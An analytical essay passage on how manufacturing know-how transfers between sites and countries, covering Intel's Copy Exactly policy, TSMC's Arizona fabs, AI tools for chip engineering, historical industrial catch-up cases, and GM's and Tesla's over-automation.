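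Engineers checked the copy by measurement at four levels. They first compared the inputs to each machine, such as gas flows and temperatures, and then the output of each step, such as film thickness. Next they compared small test circuits, and finally the finished chips. If the two sites did not match at any level, the engineers had to find the cause. Under the policy, they could not compensate by adjusting something else, because the adjustment might change a property nobody was measuring.

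Barrett announced the loss of local control at a meeting of 21 senior managers. When one asked whether they would get to vote, he replied that they would, but that he had 22 votes. Anyone could still propose an improvement, but a committee had to approve it, and the sites then adopted it together, usually within a week.

Intel reported that the first two factories to use the policy matched the development line's yield from the start, and that all three then improved together. Later factories matched it from their first trial wafers. Intel devised the policy itself and had no similar factories without it for comparison, and its engineers had also gained several years of experience with statistical control. But the drop in delay was large, from about a year to almost nothing, and a plausible reason is that engineers had fewer differences to check when something went wrong. If a new fab has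 a poor yield and differs from the original in 200 ways, its engineers have 200 possible causes to check, plus 19,900 pairs if the fault needs two differences at once. With ten differences, they have ten possible causes and 45 pairs. When one of the copied factories had a subtle fault in its metal wiring, engineers checked the few exceptions to the policy, looked for copying errors, and found a mistyped recipe within a week.

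David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, pointed out at a workshop that a company using the policy concedes how little its engineers understand the process. He called the policy "pre-scientific problem solving", according to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). The policy also lets a company move know-how that none of its staff can explain, by copying the whole setting in which the know-how works. Fogbank's makers might have kept the vital impurity this way if the old plant had still been running.

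The method requires a working original, the owner's cooperation and suppliers who will sell the same machines, so it is of little use to a rival. It usually also requires staff from one fab to spend time at the other. Appleyard and colleagues studied a company, under the pseudonym Multiplex Electronics, that had spent about six years making its fabs as alike as possible. For each transfer, its engineers compiled a large binder of specifications, with a section on patterns of failure. Both fabs partly processed more than 200 test wafers to check the match, and the company expected the new fab's yield to come within 1% of the old one's. It still brought staff from the receiving fab to the development site for six months to a year. Documents at the companies in the study often covered a single step and left out failed experiments, which survived only in an engineer's notebook or memory.

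Copying has drawbacks. Barrett admitted that it "drives a lot of our people nuts", because they want to adjust their own plant. Appleyard and colleagues warned that the restrictions could discourage problem-solving on the factory floor and make good engineers harder to keep. Insisting on identical equipment can also mean scrapping machines early, or waiting to use better ones until every site can have them. Even with copying, somebody still has to develop the next process by experiment.

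### What makes yields rise

Independent evidence supports part of Intel's account. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that companies introduced new processes more successfully if their development and production fabs had the same equipment and were close together. The paper argues that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only where they learned it, so a transfer loses it. These are comparisons between companies, so other good management practices may explain some of the difference.

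They also found that yields rose because of deliberate work by engineers, not simply because a fab produced more wafers. An earlier version of the study, which Appleyard and colleagues summarise, found that a fab could learn faster by assigning more engineers to experiments. But those engineers had to be taken from other work, so a new process slowed improvement in the older ones at the same fab, as each new model did at the car plant.

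This suggests AI could shorten the learning period by supplying much more engineering attention. But the benefit of more attention is limited because experiments on a production line are noisy. Bohn (1995) examined detailed yield data from five plants and found so much random variation in all but the best that engineers could easily miss real improvements.

A rough calculation shows how this slows learning. Suppose yields vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and an engineer wants to detect a change that adds 3 points. A conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 44 batches at the old setting and 44 at the new one. If the variation is twice as large, it needs about 175 of each. An engineer can need fewer batches by splitting each one between the two settings, so that both halves meet the same disturbances. Measurements partway through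 the process also help. But each trial still takes weeks or months, because the wafers have to pass through the fab.

### TSMC in Arizona

The largest recent attempt to move chip production is in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced in 2020 that it would build there. TSMC (2022) scheduled production at the first fab for 2024, using a process called N4, and at a second fab for 2026, using its more advanced 3-nanometre process. (These names refer to generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

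In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that the first fab would be delayed to 2025. He said there were too few workers with the specialised skills to install fab equipment, and that TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. The area's construction unions rejected this explanation and accused the company of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign labour. The two sides reached an agreement that December.

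If Liu was right, a lack of know-how about fitting out a fab caused some of the delay. TSMC already knew how to run the N4 process, because it was doing so in Taiwan. It sent hundreds of American recruits there for training, many for a year or more. In mid-2024, about half of its roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

The first fab then did better than Liu had warned. It has produced N4 chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), so it met the start year TSMC had set in 2022. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who headed TSMC's American business, reportedly told a webinar that the yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* describes the yields as comparable.

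Both claims come from organisations that want the project to look successful, and neither comes with the underlying figures. The fab's output makes them easier to believe. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was adding to TSMC's profits by July. TSMC, which had a mature process and plenty of experienced staff to send, therefore seems to have reproduced one of the most difficult kinds of manufacturing on another continent. A newcomer with the same money but without those people might have had a very different result.

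The second fab is about a year behind the 2022 plan. Workers finished the structure in 2025, and TSMC now targets volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than it had recently promised, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's third-quarter earnings call. When Liu first announced the delay in January 2024, he linked the fab's plans to American subsidies and customer demand. A year later C. C. Wei, now TSMC's chairman and chief executive, complained that permits made building in Arizona take at least twice as long as in Taiwan. None of these causes involves tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge does affect some of the wait between a finished building and saleable chips, because engineers have to install the machines and get the line to produce good chips consistently, and customers then have to test their own designs on it. TSMC has not published a breakdown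 of the delay by cause.

On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab, part of a planned $265 billion investment. Staff may become harder to find as the site grows. *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* (Morales, 2026) reports a projection that the American industry could be short 157,000 workers by 2030, and that only 3% of the country's engineering graduates go into chipmaking. On the earnings call Wei also discussed using capacity at Terafab, a fab project linked to Elon Musk, but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such plant. TSMC may believe that its methods work only under its own management, or it may simply want to keep control of the business.

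### AI and the process engineer

Fabs produce far more data than people can read, which makes them a natural place to use AI. Over eight months, Intel deployed a group of AI agents to monitor critical equipment. The agents found signs of trouble 30% faster than before, and one case alone saved about $7.5 million a year, according to the Korean news report *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'* (Lee, 2026). This helps fabs notice faults sooner, but somebody still has to correct them.

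Other systems try to find the right settings in place of an engineer. Light blurs the tiny patterns that a fab prints on a wafer, so engineers use software that follows a recipe to distort the patterns in advance and compensate for the blur. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an AI system that develops these recipes. The system gives a language model the process manuals, tools for examining the pattern, and a commercial program that evaluates each attempt. *VPEvolve* notes that the record of what engineers changed, why, and what happened is usually scattered among people, code and logs. Much of this know-how is therefore unwritten only because nobody collected it, as Cowan and colleagues would have predicted, and an AI that logs every trial leaves a better record. The system can also try recipes quickly because it tests them in software instead of waiting for wafers.

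AI has had more difficulty when it has to work out the process itself. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) reports tests of language models on atomic layer deposition, which builds a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time by letting in different gases in turn. Most of the models did very well when they had instructions to follow, but they did worse on 30 tasks in which they had to identify the right process themselves. Newer models may close this gap, since choosing a known process depends largely on published chemical knowledge.

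An older experiment measured more directly what engineers contribute. Lam Research, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, had people and algorithms compete to develop a simulated process at the lowest cost. The algorithms used a statistical model of the results so far to choose each trial. Lam's slides give a cost of $105,000 for an experienced engineer and $739,000 for an algorithm working alone. When the engineer started and the algorithm took over near the end, the cost fell to $52,000. The original 2023 paper, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers*, explains that people did better in the early stages and algorithms did better close to the target, where the tolerances were tight. Lam has since begun using the same division of labour on real wafers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering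 Expertise in the Fab*.

Those algorithms had to learn about the process almost entirely from their own trials, whereas a current language model has been trained on textbooks and would probably start much closer to the engineer's level of knowledge. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence that people will keep their early advantage, but better evidence that prior knowledge is valuable when every trial costs money.

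Some of that knowledge is specific to one fab. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) found that general-purpose models did not know enough about the specific methods and lab equipment engineers use to find out why a chip failed. *SemiFA* (2026), which describes a system that writes reports on such failures, notes that data from fab equipment is proprietary and takes specialist knowledge to interpret. A chip maker can remove much of this obstacle by giving an AI its records. If no chip maker cooperated, an AI would have to work without such records or run a fab and collect its own.

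Engineers also do much of the physical work of maintaining the machines. Samsung has set up a team to develop robots for its fabs, and *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that the robots will probably do routine maintenance first because it still depends heavily on engineers. When Intel moved a process, it listed maintenance workmanship among the things that were hard to measure, so a robot that learns this work in one fab may still need checking in the next.

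## Countries catching up with foreign industry

TSMC could send its own engineers to Arizona, but a country entering an industry that foreigners dominate has to buy the know-how, steal it or work it out. The outcome and the time it takes help show whether missing know-how blocks progress or only delays it.

### Silk machines and emigrating artisans

In the early eighteenth century, mills in Piedmont, in north-western Italy, spun silk into stronger yarn than English makers could produce. In *Can you keep a trade secret?*, Harford (2026) tells how John Lombe went there to learn the method. Teaching him would have been illegal, so he sketched the machines by candlelight while everyone slept. He brought the drawings to Derby in 1717, and he and his half-brother Thomas built what Harford calls the first large factory in the world.

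Lombe may not have needed to steal the drawings, because the Italian engineer Vittorio Zonca had published engravings of a silk mill in 1607, and the Bodleian Library in Oxford had a copy of his book by about 1620. The historian Carlo Cipolla drew attention to this copy and argued that techniques spread mainly when people moved. According to the traditional account, which dates from decades later, Lombe also brought Italian workmen home. A simpler explanation for why the book did not lead to an English mill earlier is that nobody who wanted to build one had seen it.

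Britain soon tried to keep its own skills at home. A law of 1719 punished people who recruited artisans to work abroad, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 and dropped the last restrictions on machinery in 1843. The bans did not stop the techniques from spreading, though nobody knows how many people they deterred. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for the United States without any drawings. Merchants in Rhode Island already owned imitations of English spinning machines but could not get them to work well. Slater rebuilt the machines, and by the end of 1790 they were producing yarn.

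Slater's success shows how much one experienced person could add to a set of machines, but he had also memorised the designs, so the case doesn't establish how much of his knowledge was tacit.

### Technical books in Japanese

The strongest evidence that text matters comes from Japan in the Meiji period (1868–1912). Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of the available books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

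Japanese readers were little better off at first, partly because their language had no words for much of what the books described. For "telegraph", a translator combined the characters for "electric" and "message". The government commissioned dictionaries so that all translators would use the same terms. It also employed most of the translators. The number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, and around 60% by the late 1890s.

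Many other things changed in Japan during those years, so Juhász and colleagues looked at which industries grew. They reasoned that if the books mattered, growth should have been fastest in industries with the most to learn from British inventions. To measure this, they compared the vocabulary of 460 English-language technical books, sorted by industry, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each body of text into a long list of numbers, one for each word or pair of words, with extra weight for terms that few of the texts used. The score for an industry is

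relevance = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

where P is the list for the patents and M is the list for the industry's manuals. P · M means multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results, and |P| and |M| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The score is 0 if the texts share no terms, and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored about 0.15, and lead less than 0.01.

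Juhász and colleagues compared these scores with export growth in 71 Japanese industries from the early 1880s to the years before 1910. Industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports about 12 percentage points a year faster (roughly 6 to 19, allowing for statistical error) and their productivity about 1.2 points a year faster.

Other countries had no such boom, and their higher-scoring industries tended to grow more slowly. Countries where people spoke one of the four main technical languages did better, but adding up the published coefficients suggests that they only avoided this pattern. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan gained more because it had more to learn.

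The timing also fits this explanation. Between 1875 and 1880, Japan's high-scoring industries grew more slowly than its others, as in the rest of Asia. This pattern reversed around 1890, and the reversal was clear by 1895. Japan had by then been open to trade for 37 years, so the change is hard to attribute to trade alone.

The effect of the books is harder to separate from that of the teachers. The Japanese government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who provided 9,506 person-years of work. One official said that Japan should import "a live machine" along with each dead one. The Imperial College of Engineering, founded in 1871 under a Scottish engineer, taught in English, so its students did not need translations. Its graduates would have been gaining experience in industry at about the time exports began to grow quickly. Primary schooling was also spreading quickly.

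In one of Juhász and colleagues' own examples, a Japanese cotton mill depended on people as well as text. A Japanese lord gave his technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, an English book on cotton spinning. Ishikawa could read Dutch but not English, so the book had to be translated into Dutch, which took a year. Ishikawa's mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired him. It used British machines, and British engineers came to Kagoshima to install them and teach the workers.

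Juhász and colleagues conclude that technical books were necessary for this kind of growth but not sufficient. Their main example of books not being enough is China, which had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s. Income per person hardly rose in that time, which they attribute to Mao's policies.

An AI trained on the world's technical literature already has the kind of written knowledge that Japanese readers gained access to in the 1880s, and has it in every major language. The Japanese results suggest that this is a considerable advantage. But Japanese readers also had machines and teachers, so the results do not show how much the books would have helped without them.

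### A bomber taken apart

When the Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber, it had samples but not the factory drawings or the people who had built it. In 1944 three of the aircraft made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the bombers. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart and measured its parts, used another for flight training and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947.

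Boeing had taken about as long to go from its 1940 contract for the first B-29s to a first flight in September 1942. Tupolev's team could copy the aircraft's design, but it had to work out how Soviet factories could make it. For example, American manufacturers used sheet metal in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it in millimetres. Always choosing the next thicker sheet would have made the bomber too heavy, and always choosing the next thinner one would have made it too weak. The engineers had to recalculate the structure piece by piece, and the finished aircraft was only about 1% heavier than the original.

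The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, used Soviet guns and a Soviet engine instead of copying the American ones. The engine's designer had spent years developing an American engine that the Soviet Union built under licence in the 1930s. Other equipment, such as the remote-controlled gun turrets, was new to Soviet industry. By common estimates, about 900 factories and institutes took part in the project.

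After the first flight, the Tu-4 needed about two more years of testing and repairs before it entered service in 1949. The factories built more than 800. By 1949 jet fighters could easily catch it, and the United States was testing a jet bomber. But Soviet industry had learned to make materials and instruments it could use in later aircraft. The copy took only two years to fly because the government could order hundreds of organisations to help, and because many of them already knew how to make something similar.

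### Ships built with hired help

South Korea took the more common route of paying for foreign expertise. Hyundai was a construction company with no experience of large ships when it decided to build oil tankers. In 1971 it hired A&P Appledore, a British consultancy, to help with a shipyard, and contracted the Scottish shipbuilder Scott Lithgow to provide ship designs and training. It sent staff to Scotland and recruited experienced managers from Denmark. Work on the yard at Ulsan began in March 1972. Hyundai built its first two tankers while still building the yard, and held a naming ceremony for both in June 1974.

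Hyundai built its first ship from the designs of a Scottish yard, Scott Lithgow. The economist Alice Amsden recounted in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that Scott Lithgow built ships that large in two halves because its facilities were too small to build them whole. Hyundai had plenty of room but followed the Scottish method anyway, and the halves of its ship did not fit together properly. The Scottish builders knew why they worked that way, but that reason was not in the plans.

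Hyundai later bought further help from Japan and built up its own design staff. By the 1980s it was one of the world's largest shipbuilders, and around 2000 South Korea overtook Japan as the leading shipbuilding country. Cheap labour and government-backed loans contributed a good deal. But Hyundai started with no shipbuilding experience and delivered a supertanker within about three years of signing its training contracts, which is hard to reconcile with tacit knowledge being a firm barrier.

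### Why fighters and jet engines took longer

Tankers and a 1940s bomber may be poor guides to today's most complex products. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that military technology has become much harder to imitate. Germany quickly built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China struggled to match American fighters despite reverse engineering and extensive cyber-espionage. Gilli and Gilli argue that the growing complexity of weapons has removed most of the advantage that scholars often assumed latecomers gain from other countries' research, because tiny imperfections can cause a whole system to fail. They made the same point in War on the Rocks, an online magazine, and described the long testing that modern weapons need before these faults disappear.

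Jet engines are a good example. The gas in a modern fighter's turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades it flows past. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal, with narrow passages inside for cooling air. Someone who cuts up a finished blade can measure the passages and analyse the alloy, but still has to learn by experiment how to cast thousands of blades without hidden flaws.

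China had unusually good access to one foreign engine, the Spey, because Rolls-Royce sold it a licence to build the engine in 1975, including drawings and technical help. Chinese engineers had assembled working examples by about 1980, but the programme then stalled, and China did not approve a fully home-made version until about 2003. Money shortages and changing priorities explain some of the delay. China began developing its own engine, the WS-10, in the 1980s. Early versions were unreliable, and the air force relied on Russian engines for many of its fighters until around 2020.

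Since Gilli and Gilli wrote, China's J-20 stealth fighter has begun flying with Chinese engines, a more powerful engine began flight tests on it in 2023, and two new tailless combat aircraft appeared in December 2024. Outsiders still can't compare the engines properly, because China doesn't publish how long they last between overhauls. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with foreign engines, which suggests that it is harder still to match the durability and fuel economy airlines expect.

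Gilli and Gilli were right that stolen documents did not let China catch up quickly, but their evidence supports a delay of about three decades for fighter engines, not a permanent barrier. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) adds that China had better sources than Soviet spies had, because its companies belonged to foreign supply chains and its students worked in foreign universities. If so, stolen files were only a small part of its sources.

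### China's lithography machines

China is now trying to copy a machine that may be even harder to build. The machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells it. It produces the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses the light with mirrors that take months to make. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China, and export controls now prevent it from doing so.

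Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype machine early that year that produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. The team included former ASML engineers working under false names, and Reuters' anonymous sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while cameras filmed their desks. The footage gives the project a record of manual work that otherwise only the people who did it would know.

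Even with experienced recruits, the Chinese groups still have to experiment. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, leads one of the groups working on the light source. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that his design turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. Reuters' sources said that the prototype lagged mainly because the team could not get mirrors and lenses as good as those of Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, a problem that Lin's knowledge of light sources does little to solve.

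By August 2026 the Shenzhen prototype had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. In October a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a light source made mostly from Chinese parts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its output as 15 watts, compared with about 600 for ASML's production machines. The company promised a commercial version in three to five years. However, experts told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that they doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

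China is further along with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. It planned to make about five of the advanced "immersion" type in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships about 130 a year. Even these Chinese machines depend on foreign parts. The leading model reportedly uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). American Affairs (2026) is more optimistic, describing an "era of Chinese ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment. That claim is easier to defend for etching and deposition tools, where Chinese suppliers have more than 40% of their home market, than for lithography, where they have 18%.

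AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when China will reach large-scale EUV production. The industry took 23 years to go from starting commercial EUV development in 1997 to large-scale production in 2020. If China began between 2015 and 2021 and also takes 23 years, it will reach that stage between 2038 and 2044. A second estimate, which equates the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, is 2037 to 2039.

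Both methods assume that China will move at ASML's pace, but the forecast gives reasons why it could move faster or slower. China knows that the machine is possible and can skip ASML's failed experiments, such as using xenon instead of tin. But ASML had better suppliers, and it improved its machines by working closely with leading chip makers. According to the forecast, AI could also help with the machine's software, simulations and choosing experiments, though physical trials would still limit the pace. Beijing's target of 2028, and the 2030 date that Reuters' sources thought more realistic, are for working chips from the prototype. Either date could be right without contradicting a forecast of commercial production in the late 2030s.

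### What made catching up faster

| Case | Start | First working example | Competitive product | Main channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk yarn, England | 1717 | About 1721 | 1720s | Stolen drawings, probably Italian workers |
| Cotton yarn, United States | 1789 | 1790 | Early nineteenth century | An emigrant, and imitations of English machines |
| Cotton yarn, Japan | 1856 | 1867 | 1890s | Translated books, bought machines, foreign teachers |
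| Tu-4 bomber, Soviet Union | 1945 | 1947 | 1949, but soon outdated | Three samples |
| Tankers, South Korea | 1971 | 1974 | By the 1980s | Bought designs, training abroad, foreign managers |
| WS-10 fighter engine, China | 1980s | Early 2000s | About 2020 | Foreign engines to study, and long testing |
| EUV machine, China | Between 2015 and 2021 | 2025, light only | None yet | Former ASML staff, salvaged parts, published research |

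Except in the case of the Tu-4, the countries that caught up fastest had direct help from people who had already done the work. The Soviet engineers could work from samples because they already built aircraft. Harford describes a study of East German industrial espionage by Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, which found that stolen information brought East German productivity measurably closer to West Germany's and helped most in industries that were already doing tolerably well. A country can apparently turn documents into products if it is already close to the leading producers, but it needs teachers as well if it is far behind.

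How difficult a product is to make matters at least as much as how the knowledge reaches a country. China has had former ASML engineers, real components and decades of published research, and is still years from a commercial EUV machine. Slater succeeded with only his memory and some faulty machines, but a spinning frame can go wrong in far fewer ways.

These examples are mostly famous successes, so they make catching up look easier than it is. India began developing the Kaveri engine for a fighter jet in the 1980s, but in 2008 it gave up plans to use the engine in that jet. Nikon and Canon had more experience of lithography than any Chinese company has now, but neither managed to sell a commercial EUV machine, partly because developing EUV cost more than they could expect to earn from it. Juhász and colleagues' study is less biased towards successes because it covers 37 countries and regions,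 most of which did not industrialise as Japan did.

Famous cases also leave out more ordinary imitation. Harford cites a 1985 study in which the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies how soon competitors learned the details of their new products and processes. The companies reported that it took about a year for products and 15 months for processes. Knowing the details does not guarantee being able to make the product, but most of these competitors were already in the same business.

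## Car factories that automated too much

General Motors was the world's largest carmaker in the early 1980s, but it was losing customers to Japanese companies that built better cars with less labour. It tried to catch up largely by buying machines. A machine with the know-how built in can spare its owner from learning the craft, as it did for firms that bought TEA lasers. But GM bought many machines for jobs that its engineers did not yet understand well enough to automate.

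### Robots at Hamtramck

GM had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Assembly Magazine. Estimates of the cost vary, partly because they count different things. Helper and Henderson (2014) put it at over $45 billion between 1980 and 1985, more than Toyota and Honda were worth together, but this includes acquisitions as well as automation. The Lean Blog (2016) gives $90 billion over ten years for automation. That seems too high, because GM's total capital spending was at most $10 billion or $11 billion a year (The Christian Science Monitor, *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*, 1986).

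The showpiece, a new plant at Hamtramck, in Detroit, opened in September 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985) reported that 4,500 workers and 260 robots would eventually make 60 luxury cars an hour there.

The best-known story about Hamtramck is that its painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* takes this from *Rude Awakening*, a book by the car industry analyst Maryann Keller, who also described lines that stood still for hours while technicians corrected software. The Lean Blog retells the story from another book, *Comeback*, and adds that robots fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs. In that version, a Toyota adviser, Susumu Uchikawa, had warned GM that it was combining too much untested automation with a new workforce. Some of this probably happened, but we can't tell from the retellings how often, and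 a few bad days during a launch would matter much less than a year of them.

There is better evidence that the plant performed badly. In November 1986 The Christian Science Monitor reported that GM's new automated plants in Detroit and its suburbs had substantially more staff and lower productivity than many of its American competitors' older factories. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, conceded that "the software has been a problem". The company also dropped a plan to build its next family cars on driverless carriers that would move each body between workstations, because the carriers and their computers still had too many faults.

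Hamtramck's manager, Larry Tibbitts, later told IndustryWeek that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology had improved production. Faults per car fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991, though Tibbitts gave most of the credit to involving employees. But in 1992, half of the Cadillac Sevilles built at Hamtramck needed repairs before they left the factory, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

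### An old plant under new managers

NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota, was GM's most productive American plant at the time and one of its least modern. GM had closed the factory, in Fremont, California, in 1982. Unexcused absence there had often exceeded 20%. GM and Toyota reopened it two years later, with Toyota supplying the managers, the production system and the design of the car. Helper and Henderson report that 99% of the assembly workers had worked there for GM before.

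In *The Machine That Changed the World*, Womack, Jones and Roos (1990) compared NUMMI with a traditional GM plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, and with Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. They led an MIT research programme that surveyed about 90 assembly plants, and adjusted the labour hours for differences in car size and in how much of the work each plant did itself.

| Plant | Hours of labour per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars | Parts in stock |
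|---|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham, 1986 | 31 | 130 to 135 | 2 weeks |
| NUMMI, 1987 | 19 | 45 | 2 days |
| Toyota Takaoka, 1986 | 16 | 45 | 2 hours |

NUMMI shows that GM could have gained a great deal without many new robots, and that its workers were not the problem. It does not show that robots are useless. Takaoka had many more welding and painting robots than Framingham, an old plant that turned out to be the worst American-owned one in the survey.

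Across the full survey, Womack and colleagues estimated that automation explained about a third of the differences in productivity between plants. But the most efficient plant in the world, in Japan, had automated only 34% of its assembly steps. The most automated plant, in Europe, had automated 48% and needed 70% more labour to do the same work. The researchers found that badly organised high-tech plants added about as many technicians and service staff as they saved in assembly workers, and concluded that "lean organization must come before high-tech process automation".

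GM then found NUMMI very hard to copy, even though GM owned half of it. Helper and Henderson quote a consultant's story of a GM vice-president who ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. The manager knew he could not photograph good relations between workers and managers. At NUMMI, any worker could pull a cord to stop the line. Stopping the line for a popular car could cost $10,000 a minute, and nobody could specify in advance every fault that would justify it. So managers had to trust the workers' judgement, and workers had to trust that managers would not punish them for using it.

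This looks like what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, and GM took more than two decades to adopt Toyota's methods consistently. But some of that delay came from unwillingness. One manager at Framingham told the MIT researchers that talk about NUMMI was "not welcome around here". Where managers were keen, at least some of the methods were easy to pass on. The production manager of GM's Buick City plant brought back a book describing NUMMI's six steps for solving problems, and said people on the factory floor "bought it immediately" (The Christian Science Monitor's *Buick Sets Pace for General Motors*).

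### What workers correct without recording it

Assembly workers constantly deal with variation in parts, often without telling anyone. In the 1890s the contractors of Panhard et Levassor, a Paris carmaker, measured with slightly different gauges, and their parts often warped in the hardening oven. Skilled fitters filed each part until it fitted its neighbours. Ninety years later, Womack and colleagues watched workers at Framingham struggle to attach badly fitting parts and throw the worst ones in the bin. The workers still got the cars built, but they had thrown away the evidence of what was wrong with the parts.

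Suppose GM had put a simple robot at one of those workstations. It moves a bolt to a programmed position, and the bolt goes in only if the hole is within 1 millimetre of it. If the holes' positions vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres, about 4.5% of them fall outside the limit. At 60 cars an hour, the robot fails nearly three times an hour. A worker would have felt for the hole and moved the bolt across, probably without ever mentioning it. The engineers would therefore have designed the robot with no record of the variation, and found out about it when the line stopped.

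They could then make the holes more accurate, give the robot a camera or redesign the joint. Any of these might work, but all of them take longer than moving a bolt across by hand. Stoppages also add up along the line, like defects in chipmaking. If a line has 200 robots and stops whenever one of them does, it runs about 82% of the time when each robot works 99.9% of the time, and only 13% when each works 99% of the time. (A stock of half-finished cars between workstations reduces the losses, but costs money and can hide the faults.)

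Automating too early also removes the people who would have noticed what was wrong. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, explain that every machine has quirks, and that the people around it gradually learn to limit the problems they cause. In traditional plants, specialists or the supplier usually got a new machine working and then took what they had learned to the next customer. Toyota-style plants often gave this job to the workers who would run the machine and keep improving it, a practice Japanese plants called "giving wisdom to the machine".

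Workers in GM's older plants had reasons to keep their knowledge to themselves. Helper and Henderson quote a NUMMI employee who recalled being advised never to show the next man how to do your job, because management would make one of you do both. At Takaoka, a worker who found a bad part tagged it and sent it to quality control, where staff kept asking why until they reached the original cause. Toyota's engineers therefore knew much more about the variation a robot would have to handle, and had already removed a lot of it.

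More data would have helped GM only partly. *Results*, a University of Texas student project that draws on a 1991 magazine article, describes computers at Hamtramck that produced more monitoring data than workers had time to read. An AI could read all of it today. But the sensors could record only what engineers had thought to measure, and engineers who had never studied their plant's badly fitting parts would not have known where to put the sensors.

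### Tesla's production hell

Tesla repeated much of this in the same building, the NUMMI factory, which it took over in 2010. In 2017 it began making the Model 3 there, its first car for a wider market. Tesla (2017) told shareholders that production would be "vastly more automated" than for almost any other car. In May 2017, chief executive Elon Musk said he hoped to make 5,000 a week at some point that year and 10,000 a week in 2018 (Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hitch in Nevada gigafactory slows Tesla Model 3 production*). The table draws on Tesla's announcements and on reports by BNN Bloomberg (2017) and Fortune (2018).

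| Period | Model 3s built | Tesla's target |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2017 | 260 | More than 1,500 |
| Last seven working days of 2017 | 793 | 5,000 a week by December |
| Best week before the mid-April 2018 shutdown | 2,270 | About 2,500 a week by the end of March, cut from 5,000 |
| Last week of June 2018 | 5,031 | 5,000 a week by the end of June |

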